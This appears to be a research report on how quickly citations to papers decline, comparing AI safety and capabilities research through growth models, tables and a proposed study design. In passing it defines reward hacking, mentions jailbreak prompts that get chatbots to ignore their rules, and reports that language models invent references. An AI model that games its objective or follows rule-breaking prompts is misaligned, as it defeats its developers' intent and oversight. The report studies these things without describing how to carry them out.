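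It is less clear that each generation of models will have a shorter life than the one before. Adding each model's peak age to its release year puts all five peaks between about the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. Perhaps the chat models that followed ChatGPT drew researchers away from most earlier models at around the same time. That would give the newer of these models shorter lives, because they had been out for less time when it happened. The 27% a year would then describe a single transition, and projecting it onto models released in 2026 would be a mistake.

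### What a model's lifespan means for findings made with it

Suppose a 2023 paper reports how often a certain language model repeats false claims. Two years later, most researchers have moved to other models. The number may still be correct for the old model, but anyone who wants to know about current models has to measure again. Such findings lose practical value roughly as fast as people stop using the model.

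Other findings may last longer. If the same paper shows that a change in training makes the model repeat fewer false claims, the change might work just as well on the model's successors, or it might not work at all. A model's lifespan does not indicate which, because Trišović counted the papers that used each model and did not test whether their results held for later models. The study also did not measure how long papers based on an old model continue to be cited.

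Trišović points to one case in which results failed to carry over to newer models. Researchers trained language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges did worse on answers from newer models than on the answers they were trained on. A student who builds a method around one generation of models therefore has reason to repeat the main experiments on the next.

Repeating an old experiment depends more on access to the exact version of the model than on how many people still use it, so a short lifespan doesn't rule it out. Researchers can store an open model and run it for as long as they like, as many still do with GPT-2. With a closed model, the company may withdraw it or change it without notice, even while it is popular. Since nearly all of the models in Trišović's analysis are open, their lifespans are weak evidence of how long researchers can check findings on closed models.

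## Whether AI safety papers age faster than capabilities papers

No published study seems to have measured a citation half-life for AI safety research, or compared how fast citations decline for safety papers and for capabilities papers, which are mainly about making AI systems perform better. The existing evidence is indirect: reference ages in two neighbouring topics, citation totals, and growth figures for safety research. The growth figures matter most, because safety research has grown so quickly that its references would look young even if its papers never aged.

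### Why safety research has no half-life

Safety research has no subject category in the Journal Citation Reports. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, had to define the field itself before it could count papers. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the field has no authoritative journal and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

Small changes in how AI safety is defined can greatly change citation figures. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel tried to leave out papers that researchers would probably have written anyway. A reader pointed out that the list included one robustness paper but omitted another by the same first author from the same year. Both were borderline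 under the database's criteria, but the omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the list for 2019 by a wide margin.

Safety and capabilities research also overlap in substance. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capabilities. A model may therefore score higher on one of these benchmarks because it is more capable overall.

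Studies of safety research have mostly counted papers or authors. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found 2,182 on safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because they considered citations a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's ideas.

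Other studies collected citation totals, but without the dates needed to calculate a decline in citations. Riedel and Deibel took their totals from Google Scholar using software that did not record when each citation was made. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) recorded totals for 383 papers on a single day in January 2024.

Publication dates alone would not be enough to measure how fast safety papers age if the papers were collected through citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept the roughly 3,000 that the AI model Claude confidently classified as safety research. This collection would understate any decline in citations to the original 350, because it leaves out newer safety papers that cite fewer than three of them.

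### Reference ages for reward models and evaluation metrics

Sebastian Gehrmann's *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. A reward model scores a system's answers during training so that training can favour high-scoring kinds of answers, while an evaluation metric grades answers to show researchers how well a system works. For 2025 papers, the averages mentioned earlier were 3.6 years for reward models, 5.0 for evaluation metrics, and 3.8 for the use of language models to judge other models' output.

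Gehrmann searched Semantic Scholar for each topic and took up to 300 papers a year from 2021 to 2025, because too many results beyond the first 300 were irrelevant. Samples of 100 or 200 papers led to similar conclusions. The first two topics reached the limit of 300, but the third had only 43 papers in 2025. Searching by topic name also tends to miss papers that use older terms, and researchers settled on "reward model" only recently. Gehrmann advises caution about the exact numbers in the keyword analysis.

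The two main topics, reward models and evaluation metrics, both include safety and capabilities work, so neither can represent just one of them. Developers use reward models to teach a system to refuse dangerous requests, which is safety work, but also to make its answers more useful. Many evaluation metrics help researchers improve systems by measuring the quality of translations or summaries, but some also detect false statements, which many people would count as a safety problem.

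A gap of 1.4 years between two AI topics isn't unusual. In Nguyen and Eger's figures for 2022, references in machine learning papers were also 1.4 years older on average than references in NLP papers.

Most of Gehrmann's gap comes from reward-model papers giving a larger share of their citations to very recent works. Works less than two years old received 62.2% of the citations in reward-model papers and 46.8% in metric papers. If these works were one year old on average, the rest averaged 7.9 years in reward-model papers and 8.5 in metric papers, and the difference in shares would account for over four-fifths of the gap.

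Different growth rates could easily produce this pattern. The number of papers on Google Scholar that mention reward models has risen quickly, while the number that mention evaluation metrics fell in 2024 and seemed to be falling again in 2025. In the growth model, the mean reference age is $1/(g+\lambda)$, so a difference in growth rates of only 0.08 a year would explain the whole gap.

Gehrmann takes the recency of the references as a sign that reward-model research moves fast and that new results quickly make its benchmarks irrelevant. He adds that the share of citations to works more than three years old has fallen sharply every year. But the same decline would occur in any new topic, because its earliest papers have to draw on older work from elsewhere.

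### Why citation totals don't settle the question

AI safety articles receive more citations on average than AI articles in general. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket* give worldwide averages for two overlapping periods. ETO's *AI safety* page gives newer averages by country, and ETO has matching figures for all AI articles.

| Articles | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Ratio |
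|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2017–2022 | 33 | 16 | 2.1 |
| Worldwide, 2018–2023 | 28 | 16 | 1.8 |
| US authors, 2019–2024 | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.4 |
| Chinese authors, 2019–2024 | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |

These figures are based on a very broad definition of safety that includes topics such as algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. They are also a poor measure of ageing. A paper that gets 12 citations a year for four years and then none has the same total, 48, as a paper that has had 8 a year for six years and is still cited at that rate.

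The later period leaves out 2017, whose articles had the most time to collect citations, and adds 2023, when output jumped and articles had hardly any time to collect them. The drop from 33 to 28 therefore does not show a loss of interest in safety papers. The country figures do not continue the series because ETO changed its affiliation data and field classification, as its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains.

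If anything, averages like these understate how well cited safety articles are. Safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole, so the average safety article is younger and has had less time to collect citations.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same topics, mainly ways of tricking language models into breaking their rules and the models' tendency to make things up. It found no significant difference in total citations or in citations per day since release. These results don't show whether safety papers age faster than capabilities papers, because both groups consist of safety papers and citations per day is an average since release, not a measure of how quickly citations decline.

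Chu and colleagues chose citations per day as their main measure to remove the effect of time, but this works only if citations arrive at a steady pace. A paper that gets 200 citations in its first year and none in its second averages 0.55 a day after one year and 0.27 after two. A paper that gets 100 every year averages 0.27 at both points.

### What growth alone would do

Silva and Oduro define safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, and they classify work on the robustness of narrower systems separately. By this definition, the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, an exponential growth rate of 0.73 a year. The total number of accepted papers rose from 6,946 to 20,160, a rate of 0.21 a year.

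Suppose that papers never lose relevance, so that $\lambda = 0$. If growth had been steady for a long time and each group cited only its own papers, the median reference age would be

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.73} \approx 1.0 \text{ year} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln 2}{0.21} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

for safety papers and for all papers. The threefold difference would come entirely from growth.

Equal ages would be misleading too. If the two groups turned out to have equal median reference ages, it would be tempting to say that they age equally fast. In the model, however, equal medians would mean that the slower-growing group had a relevance decay rate about 0.51 a year higher than safety papers. (All accepted papers are only a rough substitute for capabilities papers. In 2025 about 6% of them were on safety and another 6% on the ethics of AI.)

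Safety papers also cite work from outside the field. If half of their references were to safety papers and half to the wider conference literature, again assuming no ageing, their median reference age would be 1.7 years, still about half the figure for all papers.

Growth has also been uneven. The ten conferences accepted 160 safety papers in 2023, 580 in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. Of the 900 safety papers they accepted from 2020 to 2024, 64% were from 2024, compared with 30% for all accepted papers. An author in 2025 who cited safety papers at random from those 900 would therefore have cited mostly papers from the previous year.

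The size of the distortion depends heavily on the definition of safety. The next table gives the growth rate under several definitions and the median reference age that growth alone would produce if papers cited only others in the same group.

| Group | Growth | g | Median reference age if λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at ten conferences, narrow definition | 34 to 1,282 (2020–2025) | 0.73 | 1.0 year |
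| All papers at the same conferences | 6,946 to 20,160 (2020–2025) | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| Safety articles worldwide, ETO's broad definition | +312% (2018–2023) | 0.28 | 2.4 years |
| Safety articles by Chinese authors, broad definition | +365% (2019–2024) | 0.31 | 2.3 years |
| All AI articles by Chinese authors | +119% (2019–2024) | 0.16 | 4.4 years |
| Safety articles by US authors, broad definition | +66% (2019–2024) | 0.10 | 6.8 years |
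| All AI articles by US authors | +35% (2019–2024) | 0.06 | 11.5 years |

Safety research grew faster than the wider field in every comparison, so a count of reference ages would make safety papers appear to age faster under either definition. But with the broad definition, the growth rates in the two countries differ by 0.04 and 0.15 a year, far less than the 0.51 at the ten conferences.

### Lasting problems and short-lived models

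Safety papers may age slowly because the problems they describe often outlast the systems in which people first notice them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems, none of which depends on a particular model. One is how to keep a system from "reward hacking", or scoring well on its objective in ways its designers did not intend. Another, how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of resources, was still the main topic of 113 of the conference papers from 2020 to 2025 in Silva and Oduro's data.

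*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had 3,661 Google Scholar citations by August 2025 at the latest, according to a review page with the same title. That averages about 400 a year, but the yearly numbers could be rising or falling.

The opposite argument is that many safety results describe a single model. A prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules may stop working when the developer retrains it, and researchers then have less reason to study that prompt. The code can also stop working. Chu and colleagues could run the code of only 39% of the benchmark papers without modifying it. Mismatched software versions were a common cause. For example, a major update to OpenAI's programming library could break code whose authors had not specified which version to use.

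Conference papers on safety mostly fit this second description. In Silva and Oduro's count, 72% were about interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make models misbehave) or alignment training. About 94% relied on automated measurements, and only 1.7% were about agent foundations, the most theoretical category. So even if problem statements last for decades, they are too rare at these conferences to have much effect on how long the average safety paper lasts.

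Like safety papers, capabilities papers report results for particular models, though some also contain ideas that last. Language researchers were still citing the 1997 paper "Long Short-Term Memory" in 2019, for example. Safety papers would age faster overall only if their results were tied more closely to particular models than capabilities results are, and nobody seems to have tested whether they are.

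The most-cited safety papers are only a weak test of either argument. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups papers by their citation links. They identified eight groups containing 15,197 papers and described a ninth on the risks and future of AI. They named the most-cited works but did not calculate reference ages or half-lives.

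| Area | Most-cited works | Age in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) | 7 years |
| | *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) | 6 years |
| Interpretability | *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014) | 7 years |
| Reward learning | *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2009) | 12 years |
| | *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) | 17 years |
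| | *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) | 21 years |
| AI risks and futures | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 16 years |
| | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | 5 years |

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* studied images with tiny changes that cause a neural network to misclassify them. It had more than 6,000 citations by the time of Toner and Acharya's brief. Research on robustness took off only around 2017, so most of those citations probably came at least two years after publication. On the second argument, the paper should have faded quickly, because its experiments used networks that researchers soon replaced. Perhaps people kept citing it for the general phenomenon it tried to explain rather than for its results on those networks.

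The reward-learning papers fit the first argument poorly. The three longest-lasting works in that area are a survey of methods and two papers on algorithms, and none mainly describes a safety problem. Toner and Acharya link the papers' greater age to the area's steadier output in the early 2010s. On this view, growth again explains the difference between areas, because authors in reward learning had more old papers to cite.

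These comparisons also rely on total citations, which favour older works because they have had longer to collect them. The works compared are the most successful in their areas, and successful papers tend to be cited for longer. Year-by-year counts for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* would be much more informative, especially after 2022, when safety research moved towards language models.

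Riedel and Deibel's public database is an easy starting point for collecting yearly citation counts, because it contains citation totals from around the end of 2020. Subtracting those totals from the same papers' current totals would show how many citations each paper has gained since, and repeating this every year would give yearly counts. The result would describe mainly papers from safety organisations, and it would still need a comparison group of capabilities papers.

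### How to make a fair comparison

A fair study would follow safety and capabilities papers forward from publication and compare papers that started out in similar positions. The researchers would have to decide which papers belong in each group before looking at the citations. Because the definition of safety matters so much, they should run the analysis with both a narrow definition and a broad one.

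Labelling errors would make the two groups look more alike than they are. If 15% of the papers in each group belonged in the other, the measured difference between the groups' averages would be only 70% of the true one. Errors on this scale are plausible. When Silva and Oduro used a second language model to check whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, its labels matched the first model's 85% of the time, and much of that agreement could have arisen by chance.

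#### Matching the papers

The comparison should match each safety paper with a capabilities paper from the same year and conference that received a similar number of citations in its first two years. Matching on early citations helps separate ageing from success, and it partly controls for author prominence. Among the benchmark papers that Chu and colleagues studied, citations per day correlated strongly (0.71) with the most prominent author's h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record. The comparison should begin in the third year, because the matching makes the first two years similar.

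Matching would bias the comparison if safety papers generally attract more citations, as ETO's figures suggest. It would pair a typical safety paper with a capabilities paper that had an unusually good start. Some of those good starts would be luck, and citations to the lucky papers would tend to fall back afterwards, making capabilities papers seem to age faster. Matching over a longer period would reduce this bias but leave fewer years to compare.

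#### Correcting for uneven growth

Following papers forward removes the effect of growth only if growth is steady. In 2023 the conferences had one new safety paper for every earlier one published since 2020. That ratio rose to 1.8 in 2024 and fell to 1.4 in 2025. If each new safety paper cited the same number of these earlier papers, spread evenly among them, yearly citations to a 2020 paper would have risen by 81% in 2024 and dropped by 21% in 2025, with no change in its relevance. For all accepted papers, the same calculation gives changes of less than 10% a year.

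To avoid this problem, researchers can compare old and new papers within each citing year. For example, using only citations from safety papers published in 2025, they could divide the average number received by a 2021 paper by the average number received by a 2024 paper. The number of citing papers and the length of their reference lists affect both averages equally, so they cancel out. Tracking this ratio for the same matched papers over several years would show how quickly their citation rate falls relative to that of newer work.

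#### Merging versions and including forum posts

Preprints make it harder to say how old a paper is. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017 but formally published only in 2020. Riedel and Deibel's database uses the later date, so a citation to it in 2020 would have an age of zero, although the paper had been public for at least three years. Separate records for the two versions could also split a paper's citations or cause it to be counted twice. The risk of double counting was one reason Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv preprints. A single record for each paper, dated from its first public release, would solve both problems.

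Research that never becomes a formal paper is harder to count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they call central to discussions of AI safety in certain communities. Riedel and Deibel recorded some forum posts but left them out of their main analysis because their coverage of forum posts was too haphazard. They found that technical safety output fell between 2019 and 2020, but including web content would have reversed that result.

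Leaving out forum posts and reports that AI companies publish on their own websites could bias the results in either direction. Forum writers may keep discussing a paper after conference authors have stopped citing it, which would make the paper seem to age faster than it did. But if forum writers move on to new ideas sooner than conference authors do, safety research would seem to age more slowly than it does.

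A fair study should therefore include posts and web reports both as cited works and as sources of citations. It should count their links separately from formal references, because adding a link takes less effort. It also has to search as thoroughly for blog posts and company reports about capabilities as for those about safety, or the extra sources would add late citations mainly to the safety papers.

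#### Dealing with recent papers

Right-censoring is especially severe for safety papers because so many of them are new. Of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, 59% are from 2025. The simplest solution is to follow every paper for the same number of years and leave out those too recent to be followed that long. Another is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient has had the outcome being studied. Here the outcome could be the first year in which a paper's citations, relative to those of newer papers, fall to half of their starting level.

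Suppose 20 of 100 papers reach that point in the third year, which leaves 80. If 40 of those are too new to have a fourth year of data, and 10 of the other 40 reach it in the fourth year, the estimated share still above half is $0.80 \times 0.75 = 60\%$. The 40 newer papers contribute to the estimate for as long as they have been observed, so researchers do not have to guess what will happen to them later.

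It would also help to sort both groups by type of paper, such as problem statements, general methods and measurements of particular models. In both groups, citations to measurements might decline quickly while those to general methods decline slowly. Safety papers could then age faster or slower on average only because they include a different mix of types. A student choosing a topic would learn more from the results for each type than from the overall average.

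The main obstacle is the small number of older safety papers. Under the narrow definition, only 34 from the ten conferences have six years of citations after publication by the end of 2026, and only 160 have at least four. If about half the papers in each group had lost half of their citations, a comparison of 34 safety papers with 34 capabilities papers would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so a true difference of 20 points could easily go unnoticed. With 160 in each group, the standard error would be under 6 points. ETO's broad definition gives about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, more than enough for a precise comparison, but they include many on fairness and explainability that the narrow definition leaves out.

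## When citations and usefulness part ways

Reading a fall in citations as a loss of value assumes that authors who cite a paper less also use it less, and that they use it less because it has become less valid or useful. Treating a citation half-life as the time knowledge takes to go out of date also assumes that authors soon stop citing work that has lost its value.

Line and Sandison (1974), in *Progress in Documentation*, objected that writers on obsolescence rarely defined the term and often took its validity for granted. They defined it as a "decline over time in validity or utility of information" (quoted in Shahzad et al.). By that definition, most studies of obsolescence measure use rather than obsolescence.

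It is easy to confuse a decline in use with a decline in value. In *Literature Obsolescence, Dispersion, and Collection Development*, a study of loans at a university library, Hodowanec (1983) quoted Line and Sandison's warning that the two differ and that unused works may still be valuable. Three pages later, Hodowanec wrote that books in declining use "therefore, have less informational value to library patrons". On this reasoning, business books became obsolete almost four times as fast as foreign-language books, at 8.50% a year compared with 2.27%.

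The comparison is misleading even as a measure of use. Hodowanec's figures match the yearly drop in loans per 100 books, not the percentage drop. Loans of business books fell from 141 per 100 books to 22 over 14 years, and loans of foreign-language books fell from 30 to 5 over 11 years. Business books lost more loans each year because they started with more, but in proportion, loans of foreign-language books fell slightly faster, by about 15% a year against 12%.

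### Use without a citation

Authors can use a finding without citing it once everyone in the field knows it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, measured it in about a million arXiv papers. They trained a statistical model on the sentences around citations to find phrases that almost always refer to one discovery. They counted a hidden citation when a paper used such a phrase but cited none of the papers that introduced the idea.

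Meng and colleagues found 343 topics in physics with hidden citations. The papers that founded these topics had, on average, 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, and the 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8. The average probably overstates the typical case, because their fitted trend gives a topic with 5,000 ordinary citations about 1,000 hidden ones, or 0.2 for every ordinary one. A few papers like the one on inflation must pull the average up. Meng and colleagues treat their figures for single papers as provisional because the method works on whole topics.

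They found similar patterns in 818,311 computer science papers. In machine learning, for example, many papers mention deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards, without citing the work that introduced it. The topic was only a few years old at the time, so obliteration can take less than a decade.

Hidden citations, which mention a paper's idea without citing the paper, affect its measured half-life only if they become more or less common as the paper ages. If authors leave out the reference half the time in every year, the paper's citation count is too low but its rate of decline is correct. Meng and colleagues found that the chance of a paper citing the original work when it mentions the idea falls by about 20% over 20 years. If that is a relative decline, the rate is 0.011 a year. If citations to a paper fall at 0.10 a year, its use would then fall at 0.089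 a year, with a half-life of 7.8 years instead of 6.9. Even a drop of 20 percentage points, say from 60% to 40%, would be a rate of only 0.02 a year.

The correction should be smaller for ordinary papers. Meng and colleagues found that the more papers mention an idea, the less likely each one is to cite its source, and few papers become that well known. Even so, some famous papers keep their citations. The 2002 paper that introduced the translation measure BLEU was still the most cited old work in language research in 2019.

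McCain found less obliteration in another field. *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation in a Full-Text Database* searched articles, mostly from economics and management journals, for "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited information and limited ability to process it. Few of the sampled articles used the phrase without citing Simon's work directly or indirectly. But more than 90% of the sample mentioned it only in the full text, where a search of ordinary database records would have missed it, and hidden citations were more common in those articles.

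Authors often cite a later work instead of the original. For a theory linking gravity to quantum fields, Meng and colleagues found that the most common substitute was a review that the original authors helped write. For a method of simulating quantum systems, it was two books. In three of the four topics they examined closely, about 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited a work that cited the original. When they included these indirect references, the share of mentions that credited the original rose over time.

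Citing a textbook instead of the original paper makes knowledge look younger than it is. If a 2025 paper cites a 2020 textbook for a result from 1990, the citation age is 5 years instead of 35. The original paper may still have become less useful to read, because the textbook explains the result better. Students should consider that when choosing what to read, but it doesn't make the result less worth learning.

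### Useful work that goes unused

Researchers can also neglect useful work because they don't know about it. Sebastian Gehrmann's *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* gives an example. A benchmark for reward models includes a test in which a model must pick which of two translations human raters preferred. After seeing the scores on the harder pairs, the benchmark's creators suggested that such cases needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but they had not tried any of the metrics that translation researchers had already built for the purpose.

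Gehrmann ran one of these, CometKiwi, on the harder pairs. It dates from 2022 and has 550 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One of the two leading models on the test, Aya Expanse, has 32 billion.

| Correct choices on the harder pairs | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
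| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi won only on translations from English into Chinese. It nearly tied for first place on translations into German, but on translations into English it scored not far above the 50% that guessing would give. It came last on average across the four tests, with 68% against about 72% for each of the others. So the old metric could not replace the large models, but including it in the benchmark would have been informative.

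The two groups of researchers rarely read each other's work, which may explain the omission. Gehrmann found that less than 10% of their citations were to the other field's papers. CometKiwi's absence from reward-model papers is therefore weak evidence that it had nothing to offer them. This is an example of neglect by one field rather than a decline over time, since translation researchers may have cited the metric throughout.

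Some papers go almost unnoticed for many years and then suddenly attract many citations. Anthony van Raan named them "sleeping beauties" in 2004. In 2015, Ke and colleagues proposed a way to measure this pattern without a fixed cut-off for how long a paper must go unnoticed. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, then add up how far the actual yearly counts fall below the line, giving more weight to years with few citations.

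The 1997 paper on long short-term memory was a sleeping beauty, at least within language research. None of the papers Bollmann and Elliott studied cited it until 2014. Someone looking at those papers in 2013, sixteen years after its publication, would have concluded that language researchers had no use for it, though it may have been cited often in other fields all along.

Neural networks as a whole had a similar history. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, describe them as a minority programme that most of the field had discarded for decades, until the image-recognition system AlexNet brought them back in 2012. They treat each noun in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers as an idea. An idea is alive if at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years. If it fails this test for three years,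 they count it as dead, but it can come back.

People remember the neglected ideas that were later revived and forget the rest, so we can't use famous revivals to estimate how many neglected papers are undervalued. They also don't help a student much, because nobody knows in advance which papers will be revived.

A paper can also get fewer citations because researchers move to another subject. Lu and colleagues recorded 918,862 cases of computer scientists changing subfield, and 54% of these moves were into AI. Between 2017 and 2025, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55%, while the shares of systems research and theory shrank. Theorems about sorting are still true, but a smaller share of computer scientists now have a reason to cite them.

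Lu and colleagues argue that this concentration is harmful because the next breakthrough may need ideas that the current one has pushed aside. Their data on attention are much stronger evidence of the concentration than of the harm, since they did not test whether the abandoned ideas were still worth pursuing. Counting nouns can also mislead, because a word can fall out of use while the idea continues under another name. In Gehrmann's example, researchers who work on reward models and those who work on evaluation metrics use different terms for some of the same methods.

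### Citations that outlast usefulness

Authors keep citing some papers out of respect or habit. Shahzad and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which Oppenheim and Renn asked why researchers still cited the most popular physics and physical chemistry papers from before 1930. About 40% of the citations were made for historical reasons, and in the other 60% the old paper was still relevant to current research. If only the second kind counts as use, the raw citation count overstates the use of these papers by two thirds.

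A citation can even mean that the citing author considers the work outdated. When Liu and colleagues sorted the citations in language papers from 2025, 19% went to works that the citing authors disagreed with, competed with or claimed to improve on. In a field where most papers compare a new system with older ones, an old method can gather citations because newer systems outperform it.

False findings also continue to be cited. Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed the citations to a clinical trial report that a medical journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose wording they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked at papers in psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments other researchers had repeated. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated,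 and the gap stayed the same after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failed replication.

One reason may be that people don't check references carefully. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with references that matched no known work. About 85% of the references they judged to be invented were still there. If authors, reviewers and editors can all miss that a paper doesn't exist, they can easily miss that a real one has been retracted.

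### References chosen by language models

Citations are weaker evidence of what researchers use if software chooses them. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine learning papers with the references hidden, and asked it to suggest the missing references without a search engine. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. These were older than the original references, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher. The difference in citation counts remained when Algaba and colleagues compared references from the same period, so age alone does not explain it.

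*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a similar preference in ten models. The real papers they suggested had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields. This contrast exaggerates the models' bias, because human authors also prefer well-known papers. In Liu and colleagues' data, the works that human authors cited averaged between 322 and 670 citations, depending on the purpose of the citation. Overall, the models still picked works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the humans' choices, but two of the six models chose less-cited works than the humans did for citations that expressed disagreement.

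In the model by Wang, Song and Barabási, a paper's chance of a new citation rises with the number it already has. Software that recommends highly cited papers would strengthen that effect if authors accepted its suggestions. Famous papers would then be cited for longer and ordinary papers would stop being cited sooner, without any change in the value of either.

Studies of real papers have found something different. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared authors before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing, using similar authors without such signs as a control group. After the signs appeared, the apparent AI users cited works that were 0.38 years younger and 2.3% less cited, and they were 11.9% more likely to cite books. Chen and colleagues also found that the reference ages of apparent AI users have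 been falling.

Access to search may explain much of the conflict. Algaba and colleagues tested what a model could recall from training, whereas a researcher can use a model to search the current literature. Kusumegi and colleagues examined which arXiv documents people opened after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing shifted towards newer and less-cited papers, and they opened books 26% more often. This is better evidence about search than the citation data, which relies on guessing from the style of an abstract who used AI.

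Their data end in June 2024, however, and careless use seems to have grown since then. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references and used the rise in unmatched titles since language models became common to estimate how many were invented. The steepest increase began in mid-2024. By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, and the estimate for the whole year was 146,932 invented references across four large collections. In papers with at least one apparently invented reference, the real references also leaned towards more productive and more highly cited authors. Those papers probably come from the people who check least, so this pattern may not hold for everyone who uses a language model to find literature.

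Invented references have reached the conferences whose reference lists supply much of the evidence on language research. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three of these conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting. In biomedicine, Topaz and colleagues found invented references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

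At these rates, invented references have almost no direct effect on half-lives. Four references in a thousand can barely move a median, and most of them drop out of the data because databases have no record to match them to. The real references that models suggest could matter far more, because they look the same in the data as any other reference.

Text written by models may also lose some of the evidence of whether later researchers rely on a paper or have improved on it. When Liu and colleagues had six models rewrite citing sentences, only 35% to 51% of the sentences that had expressed disagreement still did so, and 13% to 31% expressed support instead. Giving one model live web search made little difference.

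### Where citation counts are good enough

With enough papers, many of these errors cancel. If the citations to each paper misstated its use by 50% in a random direction, the typical error in the average over 1,000 papers would be only about 1.6%. Wahle and colleagues similarly defend their field labels, which are often debatable for a single paper but still allow conclusions about a whole field.

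Errors that grow or shrink with a paper's age do not average out. Let $u(a)$ be how much researchers use the average paper of age $a$, and $s(a)$ the number of citations per unit of use. Yearly citations are then $c(a) = s(a)\,u(a)$, and their rate of decline is

$$-\frac{d\ln c}{da} = -\frac{d\ln u}{da} - \frac{d\ln s}{da}$$

If $s$ is constant, the last term is zero and citations decline as fast as use, even if most use goes uncited. Obliteration makes $s$ fall with age, by about 0.01 a year for the famous physics topics, while citing classics for historical reasons makes it rise. If the share of historical citations grew from zero to Oppenheim and Renn's 40% over fifty years, $s$ would rise by about 0.01 a year, and the two errors would nearly cancel.

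That would be a lucky coincidence, and it might not happen in machine learning, where a method can become a standard tool within a few years. Suppose that use declines at 0.10 a year in two fields, but $s$ also falls at 0.05 a year in the second because authors quickly stop citing common tools. The citation half-lives would be 6.9 and 4.6 years, although researchers in both fields use papers for equally long. Small differences between fields are therefore hard to interpret, including any between AI safety and capabilities papers. Counting only adoption citations would remove some of these errors, but not the ones caused by missing references.

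Citations remain the only record that covers whole fields over decades. Library loans describe only one library's readers. Counting hidden citations requires the full text of papers, and Meng and colleagues point out that commercial publishers restrict access to most of it, while citation data are free. Experts could judge whether old work is still good, but Wahle and colleagues note that such judgement is subjective and hard to quantify.

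Citation records are good enough for answering questions about attention. A doctoral student can use them to learn how far back the reference lists of comparable papers go and how long a typical paper in the field will attract notice. Researchers can also use them to detect a large, sudden change in a field's habits, such as the turn towards newer references in language research after 2014, because slow processes such as obliteration could not produce one. A large difference between fields in how fast citations decline also probably reflects some difference in use, if the comparison corrects for growth.

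But none of this justifies the second step, inferring a paper's value from its use. Averaging over more papers does not help if a whole field has moved to a new subject or overlooked the same results. A funder who sees citations to a programme's early papers halve in four years can conclude that other researchers now pay less attention to them. The funder cannot tell from citation counts whether the results still hold or whether someone starting a project today would benefit from knowing them.

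## Measuring the depreciation of knowledge without citations

Someone has to check an old result directly to find out whether it still holds. Medical researchers have done this for conclusions about liver disease. Economists have estimated how quickly company research stops earning money, and AI researchers have begun to repeat older experiments on newer models.

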